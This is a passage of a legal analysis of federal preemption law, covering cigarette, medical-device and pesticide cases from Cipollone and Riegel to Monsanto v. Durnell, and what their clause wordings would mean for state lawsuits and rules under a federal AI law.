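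In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected both arguments. They saw no way to separate concern about children seeing cigarette advertisements from concern about smoking and health. They also reasoned that the clause did not distinguish content from location, and that Congress had already regulated location by taking cigarette advertisements off the air. The state's position had also become awkward at oral argument, when its lawyer accepted that a state could not make shops remove the word "tobacco" from advertisements if the aim was to control health-related content, but maintained that it could ban cigarette advertising completely.

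Massachusetts could still apply ordinary zoning rules to cigarette billboards on the same terms as other billboards, and it could forbid sales to minors. The clause covered only cigarettes, so it did not preempt the 1,000-foot limit on advertising for cigars and smokeless tobacco. But the Court struck that limit down under the First Amendment because it would have kept truthful advertising for a legal product out of much of the state's largest cities. The cigarette rule would probably have failed too, even under a narrower preemption clause.

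The companies lost the next case by five votes to four. Maine smokers of "light" cigarettes sued Philip Morris USA and its parent company under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, alleging that the companies knew the word "light" was misleading. Testing machines measured less tar and nicotine, but people covered the ventilation holes with their fingers or took bigger puffs, so they inhaled as much as before. The companies argued that the complaint was obviously about smoking and health.

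In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court majority answered that "based on" describes the state's rule, not how someone uses it. Maine's statute prohibited deception in general and did not mention smoking or health. The Massachusetts attorney general had used a similar statute to write new rules aimed at tobacco, while the Maine smokers were enforcing the general prohibition as it stood.

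If a federal AI law had a clause worded like this one, a state could probably use a general consumer protection statute to sue a developer for lying about its safety tests. The state could not use the same statute to issue special disclosure rules for AI.

### The 2009 reopening and New York City's signs

Congress gave states back some authority over cigarette advertising and promotion in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The U.S. Code now lets states and cities restrict the "time, place, and manner, but not content" of that advertising and promotion, through rules that take effect after the Act did. A limit like the one in Massachusetts could now avoid preemption, although it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

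In September 2009, New York City's Board of Health ordered tobacco retailers to post a sign beside each cash register or each tobacco display. Retailers could choose a sign showing a cancerous lung, a decayed tooth or a brain damaged by a stroke. The city argued that it was regulating the sale of tobacco, not its promotion.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *23-34 94th St. Grocery v. N.Y.C. Bd. of Health* (2012). It held that a shop display is a form of promotion and that a warning next to the display has practically the same effect as a warning on it. The city had hurt its case by stating that the signs were meant to "counteract tobacco advertising". In 1994, the court had taken a similar view of a city rule requiring one health message for every four tobacco advertisements on taxi roofs. That rule didn't change the advertisements, but it put a condition on displaying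 them.

The ruling still allowed the city to require shops to keep cigarettes behind the counter, which affects the place and manner of display. The city could also pay for its own campaigns, but it could not make retailers post its message beside the product.

The Second Circuit also worried that the city's pictures would compete with the graphic warnings Congress had ordered in 2009 for every pack. Those federal warnings have still not appeared. A federal appeals court rejected the first set on First Amendment grounds in 2012. FDA finished a second rule in March 2020. Its 11 warnings cover some of the less familiar risks of smoking, according to FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements*.

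Cigarette companies have held up the second rule ever since. A Texas court blocked it in 2022, was reversed on appeal in 2024 and then postponed the rule on other grounds. A Georgia court struck it down in 2025 because FDA had not disclosed key data for public comment. On August 18, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas postponement in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). The judges thought FDA probably had no power to require eleven warnings when Congress had listed nine. FDA's appeal in the Georgia case was still pending then. If the agency loses, a new rule could take years, according to JD Supra's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit*.

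The warnings on cigarette packs still date from 1984 because the federal update is held up in court. The 2009 Act lets FDA require different statements on packs but gives states no such power, so they cannot require new warnings themselves in the meantime.

### Four common wordings, from wide to narrow

The cigarette clause uses "with respect to", while other federal statutes connect the preemption to its subject with different words. Four of the most common, each with a case that shows its reach, are these:

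| Wording | Statute and case | Displaced | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relating to" | Airline Deregulation Act; *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) | Claims under a general consumer fraud law over cuts to frequent-flyer benefits | Claims that the airline broke its contract |
| "With respect to" | Cigarette labeling law; *Lorillard* (2001) | Limits aimed at the location of cigarette advertising | Zoning rules for all billboards |
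| "Different from, or in addition to" | Federal Meat Inspection Act, in nearly the same words; *National Meat* (2012) | Extra rules on how slaughterhouses handle animals | Rules that match the federal ones |
| "Expressly regulates" | CAN-SPAM Act; *Omega World Travel* (2006) | A state penalty for trivial errors in commercial email | General laws such as trespass |

"Relating to" has the widest reach because it covers any state law connected with the subject. The Illinois statute in *Wolens* was a general law against consumer fraud, much like the Maine statute in *Altria*. The Court still barred its use against the airline because applying it would have affected the airline's rates and services. But since almost anything relates to anything else, the Court has had to set limits. In another 1995 case, under a similarly worded federal law on employee benefits, it let New York keep hospital-bill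 surcharges that raised benefit plans' costs only indirectly.

The phrase "with respect to" can preempt nearly as much state law as the airline law's "related to". In *Lorillard*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to resolve harder questions about indirect connections because the Massachusetts rules expressly targeted cigarette advertising. General laws on deception survived in *Altria* mainly because the cigarette labeling law also includes the words "based on smoking and health", which have no equivalent in the airline law.

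The phrase "different from, or in addition to" requires comparing the state rule with the federal one. A state rule that copies the federal standard survives, though it might not under the two wider phrases. How much this protects states depends heavily on how much the federal law requires. If it requires very little, almost every useful state rule is an addition and is therefore preempted.

Whether a state law "expressly regulates" a subject depends on how the state wrote it. In *Omega*, the court held that federal law preempted the claim under Oklahoma's email statute but not the trespass claim, which failed because eleven unwanted messages had done no real harm to the recipient's computers. A 2026 draft of a federal AI bill uses a similar phrase, "specifically regulating".

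The order in the table is only a rough guide, because the nouns matter as much as the verbs. "Relating to" can displace less state law when attached to a narrow subject than "expressly regulates" does when attached to a broad one. The cigarette clause went from "statement" to "requirement or prohibition", and that change mattered more than any connecting phrase. For smokeless tobacco in 1986, Congress chose narrower nouns, barring only statements required by a "State or local statute or regulation", as reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 4406*, and expressly preserved damages suits.

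The clause bars state advertising rules only for cigarettes whose packs carry the federal label, so a company that leaves the label off loses the protection. A federal AI law could similarly shield a developer from state rules only while it complies with the federal ones.

### Redrafting a rule to get around the clause

A state that loses one rule may try to reach the same result with different wording. *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) shows the limits of this approach. In 2008 an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing cows too sick or injured to walk. California responded by forbidding slaughterhouses to buy, butcher or sell the meat of any animal that couldn't walk, and by requiring them to kill it humanely at once. Federal rules were less strict for pigs. An inspector could examine a pig that couldn't walk and might allow its slaughter for food.

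The federal clause covered the "premises, facilities and operations" of inspected slaughterhouses. California argued that its ban on selling the meat was outside the clause because the sale happened after the slaughterhouse had finished its work. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Banning a slaughterhouse from selling a pig's meat in effect bans it from butchering the pig. On California's theory, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced without following that rule.

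The test is what the state rule makes a company do in the area Congress reserved. What the state calls the rule and when the penalty applies don't matter much. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning when it treated a sign beside a cigarette display as a change to the display. If Congress barred states from adding to developers' safety duties, a state could not expect to require audits by banning the sale of unaudited models.

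The test has limits. Lower courts had upheld state bans on slaughtering horses for human food, and California argued that its law was no different. The justices replied that a horse ban keeps the animals out of the slaughterhouse, while California was telling slaughterhouses what to do with pigs that had already arrived. They also expected general laws, such as building codes and workplace safety rules, to keep applying.

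*Altria* and *National Meat* are compatible, though they can seem to conflict. A general law can survive preemption even if it heavily affects a protected industry, provided the clause reaches only rules based on a particular concern. Clever wording does much less to save a rule aimed at the industry. States have more room to redraft around "expressly regulates" than around the other phrases, because they can broaden a law until it no longer singles out the protected subject. A court might still look past the wording if the broader law affected no one else in practice.

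### Did the weak label protect the industry?

The record partly supports the view that the cigarette label was a small concession that protected the companies from anything stronger. One of the 1965 Act's two stated purposes was to protect commerce from varied and confusing regulations. The Act replaced the FTC's warning of death from cancer with "may be hazardous", and advertisements carried no federally required warning until seven years after the FTC's original start date.

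Figures from 1983 quoted by the Second Circuit show that about 20% of people still did not know that smoking causes cancer, and that half of women did not know it raises the risk of stillbirth and miscarriage. A blunter label might have taught more people sooner, but these figures don't show how many.

The clause's limit on state advertising rules probably restricted states most in its early years, before the Supreme Court gave commercial advertising substantial First Amendment protection in the mid-1970s. If California's 1969 bill had become law, preemption would have been a major obstacle to its ban on print advertising. By the time Massachusetts acted in 1999, the Constitution also barred much of what the clause preempted.

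It is less clear that the companies planned the label as a defense against lawsuits. They had been fighting such suits since the 1950s, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted that *Cipollone* appeared to be the first in which they argued that the clause preempted the claims. That argument defeated claims that their advertising after 1969 should have carried better warnings. A warning on every pack also made it easier to argue to a jury that the smoker had known the risk. The Cipollones received no money from the surviving claims and dropped the case later in 1992.

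The 1969 Act also included a strong measure, a nationwide ban on broadcasting cigarette commercials. But the ban benefited the companies too, because the Federal Communications Commission had required stations that ran the commercials to broadcast information on the dangers of smoking. Without the commercials, that requirement no longer applied.

States kept most of their other powers. A Senate report on the 1969 Act said the clause would not affect taxes, the sale of cigarettes to minors or bans on smoking in public buildings. State lawsuits went further than state advertising rules could. In November 1998, Massachusetts and more than 40 other states settled their claims against the major manufacturers in exchange for payments and permanent restrictions on the companies' conduct. The following year, the companies spent substantially less on outdoor and transit advertising, but their total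 spending on advertising and promotion rose to a record $8.24 billion, with large increases in promotions inside shops.

The weak label thus protected the industry, but only from state rules on labels and advertising and from some lawsuits about warnings. States could still make cigarettes more expensive and limit where people smoked them, because Congress had kept the clause's subject narrow. A clause covering the whole development of AI models would leave states with far fewer alternatives, even if its verb were no broader than the cigarette law's.

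## Deciding whether damages suits are displaced too: medical devices and Riegel v. Medtronic

Most preemption clauses list the kinds of rules states may not make, without mentioning lawsuits. Such a clause can still bar tort claims, which are lawsuits for damages based on duties that come mostly from state judges' decisions, such as the duty to design products with reasonable care.

In *Cipollone*, the justices barred some suits over cigarette advertising by treating the duties those suits sought to enforce as state "requirements", though no opinion on that point had a majority. In 2008, the Supreme Court made that reasoning a general rule in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a case about a heart catheter.

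### Why Congress acted in 1976

Until 1976, companies could sell a new medical device in the United States without first showing the federal government that it was safe or effective. The FDA could go to court over a device made in dirty conditions or sold with false claims, but usually only after the device had hurt someone. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) describes a government study group that linked devices to more than 10,000 injuries and 700 deaths in ten years.

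The best-known failure was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million women in the United States used between 1970 and 1974. By early 1976 its users had filed more than 500 lawsuits, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg recounted in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

California passed a law in 1970 that required state approval for new medical devices, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on devices. That year Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which gave FDA power over new devices and took much of that power from the states. The preemption clause, in the U.S. Code's *State and local requirements respecting devices*, covers any state "requirement" for a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones and relates to safety, effectiveness, or any other matter that the federal requirements address.

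FDA can exempt a state rule from preemption if the rule is stricter than the federal one or if local conditions make it necessary. A House report named California's approval law as a good candidate. But the 22 exemptions in force in 1995 all concerned the sale of hearing aids, so the power did little to preserve stricter state rules.

### Approval and clearance

The Amendments sort devices into three classes by risk, from Class I (such as elastic bandages) through Class II (powered wheelchairs) to Class III (replacement heart valves). A new Class III device is supposed to go through premarket approval. The manufacturer submits its studies, its manufacturing methods and its proposed label, and FDA decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. FDA weighs the likely benefits against the risks, so it can approve a dangerous device if the alternatives are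 worse. After approval, the manufacturer generally needs FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

Congress also let companies sell a new device without premarket approval if FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to one already exempt. Existing devices were exempt because Congress could not pull them all off the market while FDA reviewed them, and it didn't want to give their makers a monopoly by keeping similar new devices out. This easier route is called clearance, or the 510(k) process, after a section of the statute. Congress expected FDA to finish the approvals fairly quickly, but the agency couldn't keep up, and clearance became the usual route to market even for Class III devices.

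| | Premarket approval | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What FDA decides | Whether the device is reasonably safe and effective | Whether it is equivalent to an older device |
| Average review time | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Devices in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| Suits claiming a bad design | Barred, unless the company broke federal rules | Allowed |

The review times come from a 1987 congressional hearing, and the Court still used the 1,200-hour figure in 2008. By the 2005 count, only about 1% of devices took the route that now protects manufacturers from most lawsuits, but those can include devices that keep people alive.

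### *Lohr*: a cleared device

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker that doctors implanted in 1987. Medtronic made its lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. When FDA cleared the lead in 1982, it warned Medtronic by letter that clearance did not "in any way denote official FDA approval" and that the company would break the law if it gave customers that impression.

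Medtronic nevertheless argued that the clause barred her whole case. All nine justices rejected that argument for the design claim. Justice John Paul Stevens explained in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) that FDA had compared the lead with older ones, so if the older device was dangerous, the new one could be too. FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form, so there was no federal design requirement that a state duty could differ from.

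Five justices also let Lohr sue over how Medtronic had made and labeled the lead. Federal rules covered those subjects, but they applied to nearly every device. The manufacturing rules filled fewer than ten pages and included a duty to keep certain workers "clean, healthy, and suitably attired". Stevens contrasted these general rules with a case in which the government had weighed the competing interests on a specific question and ordered companies to follow its answer. He relied partly on an FDA regulation under which only federal requirements specific to a particular device preempt state requirements.

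Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote, but he rejected the idea that the clause would almost never affect lawsuits. He imagined a federal rule requiring a 2-inch wire in a hearing aid, which would prevent a state agency from requiring a 1-inch wire. If a jury could still make the company pay for failing to use a 1-inch wire, it would have more power than the state's own officials. The four dissenters agreed with him that tort duties could be "requirements", so five justices accepted Medtronic's main legal argument even though the company lost the case.

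### *Riegel*: an approved device

In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor tried to open a blocked and heavily calcified artery with Medtronic's Evergreen Balloon Catheter. According to the label, doctors should not use the catheter in arteries like his or inflate it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife Donna sued Medtronic in New York over the catheter's design, label and manufacture. He died before the case reached the Supreme Court, and she continued it.

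FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994. The Court asked two questions:

1. Has the federal government set requirements that apply to this particular device?
2. If so, do the claims rest on state requirements about safety or effectiveness that differ from the federal ones or add to them?

On the first question, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished the catheter from Lohr's pacemaker lead because FDA had examined the catheter itself for safety and Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as the approved application described. On the second, he held that, "[a]bsent other indication," a statute's reference to a state's "requirements" includes duties made by judges. Eight justices ruled for Medtronic, though Stevens did not join this part of the opinion.

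Scalia also argued that a state legislature or agency could at least be expected to compare the lives a device saves with the lives lost because of it. A jury, he wrote, sees only the injured person, because "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". If a jury made Medtronic pay for not selling a safer but less effective catheter, it would disrupt the FDA's decision as much as a state regulation would.

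Stevens agreed with the result but thought this account of juries was wrong. Juries apply legal rules but don't make them, so the state's requirement is the underlying duty, not the verdict. Scalia's practical argument makes sense when experts have spent 1,200 hours comparing a device's risks and benefits, but it makes much less sense when nobody in government has made that comparison.

Donna Riegel also argued that New York's duty of care applied to all products, so it was not a requirement "with respect to" devices. Stevens had accepted a similar argument in *Lohr*. Scalia rejected it because the clause prohibits states from keeping any such requirement in effect "with respect to a device", and she was asking New York to apply its general duty to a catheter. The device clause has no equivalent of the words "based on smoking and health", which kept Maine's general ban on deception from being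 preempted in *Altria* ten months later.

The trial court held that federal law did not preempt the Riegels' claims that Medtronic had broken an express promise and had not made the catheter to federal standards. It later ruled for Medtronic on both without a trial. Medtronic would have had a good defense to the other claims too, since the doctor had ignored the label, but the Supreme Court's rule applies equally to patients with much stronger cases.

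### Ginsburg's dissent

Ginsburg, the only justice who would have let the suit continue, argued that Congress had written the clause to deal with state approval systems like California's. She found no sign in the legislative record that anyone meant to stop injured people from suing. Members of Congress knew about the Dalkon Shield lawsuits and passed the Amendments to give patients more protection. Congress had also required federal approval of new drugs since 1938, and patients had continued to sue over approved drugs.

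She also pointed out that the Amendments gave injured patients no federal compensation, and she found it hard to believe that Congress would have taken away their only remedy without discussing it. For many years FDA had taken a similar view, treating its approval and state lawsuits as separate layers of protection, but the government had changed its position by the time it supported Medtronic in *Riegel*.

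In Ginsburg's view, manufacturers didn't need a complete bar on damages suits. In most states, a company could show the jury that the FDA had approved its product, as evidence that it had been careful. It could also ask a judge to dismiss a claim that conflicted with the approval.

Scalia answered that the text was clear and that Congress did not have to confirm its meaning in a committee report. If one had to guess at Congress's motives, he added, the wording suggested more concern for patients who would go without new devices if juries in 50 states could judge every innovation. Stevens said this policy argument came from the Court, not Congress.

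Ginsburg probably had the better account of what Congress intended in 1976. Stevens accepted her history but voted against her because he thought the word "requirement" covered more than Congress had foreseen. A sponsor's assurance that an AI bill leaves lawsuits alone would therefore offer little protection if the bill's text could be read to bar them.

### What injured patients were left with

Patients could still seek damages through a parallel claim, which is based on the company breaking FDA's rules. That doesn't help someone hurt by an approved device made as FDA required. FDA can order a company to repair, replace or refund a device, but it cannot make the company pay for a patient's injuries. The clause also leaves medical practice to the states, so a patient may be able to sue the doctor, but that is little help when the device caused the injury.

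The ruling soon had a large effect on lawsuits over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, which connected implanted defibrillators to the heart. Some leads fractured and gave patients needless shocks, and Medtronic stopped selling them in October 2007. MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009) linked the leads to at least five deaths and put the number of cases before a federal judge in Minnesota at about 1,200. In January 2009 the judge dismissed the patients' joint complaint because of *Riegel*. Health Imaging's *Medtronic Fidelis suits dismissed due to preemption precedent* reports that he would also dismiss each individual case unless the patient could show it survived preemption.

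A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in October 2010. To win, the patients would have had to persuade a jury that Medtronic should have designed, made or labeled the leads differently from what the FDA had approved (Mondaq, 2010). One judge dissented in part, objecting that patients had to identify the exact federal specification Medtronic had violated before they could demand the company's documents. In his view, the court was dismissing more than two hundred "potentially meritorious lawsuits on a technicality".

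Some of the Sprint Fidelis patients did receive compensation. Medtronic settled the pending claims before the appeals court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2012). But a judge had already dismissed the patients' case when they negotiated, which probably lowered what they could get.

The Congressional Research Service also cites a count of 75 lower-court rulings on approved devices between February 2008 and July 2010, 77.3% of which found the claims preempted or too thinly argued to escape preemption. The surviving claims mostly involved manufacturing defects, broken promises, or design changes that the FDA had not approved. The count leaves out people who never sued because a lawyer told them they would lose. Five years after the decision, Law360's *Riegel Loophole Keeps PMA Device Cases Afloat, Barely* reported that device makers were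 facing fewer lawsuits.

Congress considered a bill in 2009 to allow the lawsuits that *Riegel* barred, but did not pass it. Courts still apply the ruling. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the state claims against the maker of a cochlear implant, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025).

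Lawsuits had not served patients especially well before 1976. Thomason and colleagues note that the maker of the Dalkon Shield went bankrupt after more than 200,000 claims, and that most of the women received only about $750 to $2,000. That is a good reason to review devices before anyone uses them, but a weaker reason to bar suits over dangers that reviewers miss, especially when a problem appears only after thousands of people have the device.

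Several justices raised that problem when they heard *Riegel*. Justice Anthony Kennedy asked whether a manufacturer could keep selling a device after discovering new risks, while the FDA considered the same information. Medtronic's lawyer said yes. Ginsburg noted in her dissent that the Court had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval.

### Whether a transparency law could end lawsuits over AI

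Suppose criminals use a frontier AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for releasing the model carelessly. Under a federal law modeled on California's SB 53, the developer would have published a safety framework and a report on the model, but no official would have decided that the model was safe enough to release.

If that law copied the device clause word for word, the hospital's claim would be much closer to *Lohr* than to *Riegel*, because the government would have received some documents but set no requirement for how the model should behave. The model would have had even less federal review than Medtronic's pacemaker lead, which FDA at least compared with earlier products.

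A claim that the developer should have warned the public would be more likely to be preempted. The federal law would impose disclosure duties, and a court might decide that a state duty to disclose more was "in addition to" them. That argument would be stronger if Congress listed precisely what a report must contain. A transparency law could therefore block some lawsuits over what a developer failed to tell people while allowing suits over what it built.

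Even for design claims, *Lohr* offers less protection than it seems. The majority relied on the presumption against preemption and on an FDA regulation that limits preemption to specific requirements. An AI law might lack such a regulation, and the presumption has since weakened. The four dissenters in *Lohr* thought that even general manufacturing rules should preempt state claims, because the clause covers "any requirement" and doesn't mention specificity. A court today could find their reading more natural.

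Congress could also avoid the comparison with *Lohr* by wording the clause differently. Stevens observed in a footnote that the cigarette law itself defined the area closed to the states, whereas the device clause preempted little until FDA issued specific requirements. An AI bill could follow the cigarette model and prohibit "any requirement relating to the catastrophic risks of frontier models", so that a court would not need to find a matching federal duty. Under *Riegel*'s default reading, "requirement" would include the duty of reasonable care, and the hospital would probably lose its suit. The developer would have more protection than the maker of an approved heart valve, even though no official had reviewed the developer's model.

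Scalia's practical argument would not justify that result, because a jury would have no expert judgment to upset. But his reading of the word "requirement" does not depend on that argument, and lower courts would have to start from that reading. The hospital's lawyers would need to find in the statute the "other indication" he mentioned.

Thomason and colleagues propose a preemption clause for health care AI like the one for medical devices, along with stronger FDA oversight of the AI products. This is closer to the arrangement in *Riegel* than a transparency law would be. They note that the device clause does not explicitly preempt tort suits. That is correct, but the Riegels lost under the same wording, so the proposal would need to address lawsuits directly.

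If Congress wants to end some suits, it can give injured people another way to get compensation. For example, people harmed by certain vaccines must, before suing, apply to a federal program that pays limited compensation without requiring proof of fault. The Medical Device Amendments created no similar program, and the AI bill imagined here would not either.

Congress can help preserve damages suits by preempting a state "law or regulation" rather than state "requirements." In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court considered a boating law that barred any state "law or regulation" not identical to a federal one. It allowed a suit over an outboard motor sold without a propeller guard to continue, partly because another provision preserved liability under judge-made law. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to write a specific exemption whenever it uses "requirements"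 but wants to preserve such suits. Congress had already done so in two amendments to the food and drug laws after *Cipollone*, stating that their preemption clauses did not affect product liability suits.

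## Using state remedies to enforce the federal standard

If a clause bars only state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, a state can attach its own remedies to a matching duty, including damages for people hurt when a company breaks it. Lawyers call the state's duty a parallel requirement. The parallel claims that patients can still bring after *Riegel* are lawsuits to enforce such requirements. Their effect depends partly on how closely courts require the state and federal duties to match.

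### From pacemakers to peanut fields

The doctrine took shape in *Lohr*, the pacemaker case. Lora Lohr argued that even if FDA's manufacturing rules counted as federal requirements, Florida could still make Medtronic pay damages for breaking them. Justice Stevens agreed, reasoning that damages only give a manufacturer "another reason" to obey its existing duty and don't create a new one. Florida might also make Lohr prove that Medtronic had been careless, which FDA's rules did not require. In Stevens's view, that made the state duty narrower than the federal one, and it would be strange to preempt a state rule for requiring less of the company.

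Nine years later, in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to pesticide labels. Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers alleged that Dow's weedkiller Strongarm had stunted their crops. The label recommended it wherever peanuts grow, but the farmers said Dow knew or should have known that it would do damage in alkaline soil like theirs. Before the next season, Dow obtained a new label for use in Texas and two other states, which warned against using Strongarm on such soil.

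The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A lower court had dismissed almost the whole case under this clause, reasoning that a verdict for the farmers would induce Dow to change its label. Seven justices rejected that test. Stevens wrote that a requirement is "a rule of law that must be obeyed", and that a verdict that merely gives a company a reason to change its label is not one. The clause therefore did not bar the claims about design, testing, manufacture and broken warranties, since none of those duties governed what Dow had to print on its label.

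The claims for fraud and failure to warn did concern the label, so they could survive only if the state duties were equivalent to the federal ban on "misbranded" pesticides, meaning those with labels that are false, misleading or missing necessary warnings. The two laws could be worded differently, but if Texas law treated more statements as false than federal law did, the clause would preempt Texas law to the extent of the difference. The Court left that comparison to the lower court. It added that a trial judge should explain the federal standard to the jury if the company asks, so that nobody is held liable under state law unless they would also be liable under federal law.

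Dow and the federal government warned of a "crazy-quilt" of standards if juries in 50 states could interpret the federal ban. The Court had seen no evidence of one, although people had been suing pesticide makers for decades. It also said a state could make breaking a federal labeling rule an offense and set its own penalties. Justice Clarence Thomas, who disagreed with parts of the opinion, agreed that the clause allows states "to add remedies" but not to change the rules for deciding who is liable.

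The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the principle for medical devices at the end of *Riegel*, but this did not help Donna Riegel. She did not argue that her claims were parallel until after the Court had agreed to hear the case, so the justices refused to consider the argument.

### Lying to the agency

Many federal laws require companies to give information to an agency, and a company that lies to the agency breaks federal law. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out lawsuits over such lies for medical devices, even though the federal violation might make these suits look like parallel claims.

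AcroMed wanted to sell bone screws for spinal surgery, but FDA twice refused to clear them. With the help of a consulting firm, Buckman, AcroMed then split the device into parts, renamed them and applied to sell them for use in arms and legs. FDA cleared the parts in 1986, and surgeons used the screws in spines, which the law allows. About 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many patients alleged that the two companies had deceived FDA about the intended use, and that the screws would otherwise never have reached the market.

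All nine justices ruled against the patients. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven of them, reasoned that a company's dealings with a federal agency are a federal matter from beginning to end, so the presumption against preemption did not apply. FDA can investigate and punish lies itself, and it has to balance safety against getting useful devices to patients quickly. If juries could also punish applicants, some might send the agency many documents it did not want, and others might not apply. Congress had also reserved enforcement of the statute to the federal government.

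Rehnquist inferred this conflict without relying on the express preemption clause, so a claim can satisfy the clause and still fail under *Buckman*. He distinguished *Lohr* because Medtronic's duty to make pacemakers carefully did not depend on the federal statute, while the bone-screw patients' fraud claims existed only because federal law required the companies to give FDA information.

Stevens, joined by Thomas, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. FDA knew about the alleged fraud and had left the screws on sale, so the patients could not show that the truth would have kept the screws off the market. If FDA had found fraud and removed the product, Stevens would have let patients sue, because a jury would not have had to guess what the agency would have done. That exception seems sensible, but the majority did not adopt it.

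### A narrow gap

Under *Riegel*, the preemption clause bars a patient's claim unless the company's conduct broke federal law, and *Buckman* bars the claim if that violation is its only basis. A claim can therefore succeed only if the violation also breached a state duty that would exist without the federal statute. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that upheld the dismissal of the Sprint Fidelis cases in 2010, called the space left for patients a "narrow gap".

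Courts have disagreed about how far patients can use state remedies to enforce federal standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2012) noted, and one dispute concerns how much patients must know when they sue. The Eighth Circuit had required them to cite an exact federal specification, but the Seventh Circuit did not in *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010). Margaret Bausch had received an artificial hip six days after FDA told the manufacturer that its production methods broke federal standards. The court let her case proceed without a precise citation because many of the documents she would need were confidential until she could demand them in the lawsuit. For that reason, the Seventh Circuit's rule seems fairer.

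Courts have also disagreed over claims that a device maker failed to report injuries to FDA as federal law requires. The Eighth Circuit rejected the Sprint Fidelis patients' claim that Medtronic had sent its reports late, because it saw the claim as an attempt to enforce the federal statute, which *Buckman* forbids. The Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), brought by a man left paralyzed after complications from a pain pump. The judges reasoned that Arizona already required manufacturers to warn of dangers, and that a manufacturer could sometimes meet that duty by warning a third party such as FDA. Some of the judges added that the patient would still have to prove that a proper report would have reached his doctors in time.

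The Arizona Supreme Court later undercut this reasoning in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), holding that established Arizona law contained no duty to report injuries to the FDA. A parallel claim can therefore survive federal preemption and still fail because the state has no matching duty.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The Supreme Court narrowed *Bates* in 2026. John Durnell had used Roundup, a glyphosate-based weedkiller, for about 20 years when doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had put no cancer warning on the label. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, but the Environmental Protection Agency had concluded repeatedly since 1991 that it was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved Roundup's label without a warning.

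The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the verdict by following *Bates*. Both Missouri law and the federal ban on misbranding require adequate warnings, so the court considered the duties equivalent. Most courts that had faced the question in Roundup cases agreed, though the Third Circuit did not.

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026, seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Missouri court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the comparison of general duties was at "far too high a level of generality". Before EPA approves a label, it must decide that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. The manufacturer must then use that label until EPA approves or requires a change. Kavanaugh concluded that the approved label was the federal requirement, and that a cancer warning would add to it. He relied heavily on *Riegel*, where FDA's approval of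 a catheter had the same effect under a nearly identical clause.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Under FIFRA, registering a pesticide with EPA is evidence that its label complies, but never a defense to a violation. If an approved label can still be illegal, she argued, the approval can't conclusively determine what federal law requires. As an example, she cited a Roundup label that EPA approved in 1999. The label did not mention leaks, and EPA then penalized Monsanto because the product could leak onto people who followed the directions.

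She also pointed out that the Court in *Bates* had sent the farmers' claims back to be compared with the general ban on misbranding, which would have been pointless if EPA's approval had settled the matter. Kavanaugh answered that EPA had stopped reviewing pesticides' effectiveness in 1979 and so had never judged Strongarm's claims about peanuts, but that it does review safety warnings. Jackson replied that the main holding of *Bates* did not depend on that difference.

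The dissent reads *Bates* more faithfully. The majority's best argument is that it was unfair for Missouri to punish Monsanto for using a label that, on the majority's reading, EPA required. Jackson disputed that reading, citing at least six occasions when EPA let companies add cancer warnings without its prior approval. EPA's judgment on glyphosate was also less settled than its long record suggests, since a federal appeals court had thrown out the agency's 2020 decision on the chemical. Under *Durnell*, the label preempts a state warning until EPA acts, even while the science behind the label is in dispute.

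Several parts of *Bates* survive:

- Claims about design, testing, manufacture and broken warranties still fall outside a clause limited to labels.
- A state can still enforce a general duty on a question the agency has not decided, such as whether a weedkiller harms peanuts.
- A state should still be able to award damages if a company omits a warning that EPA ordered.

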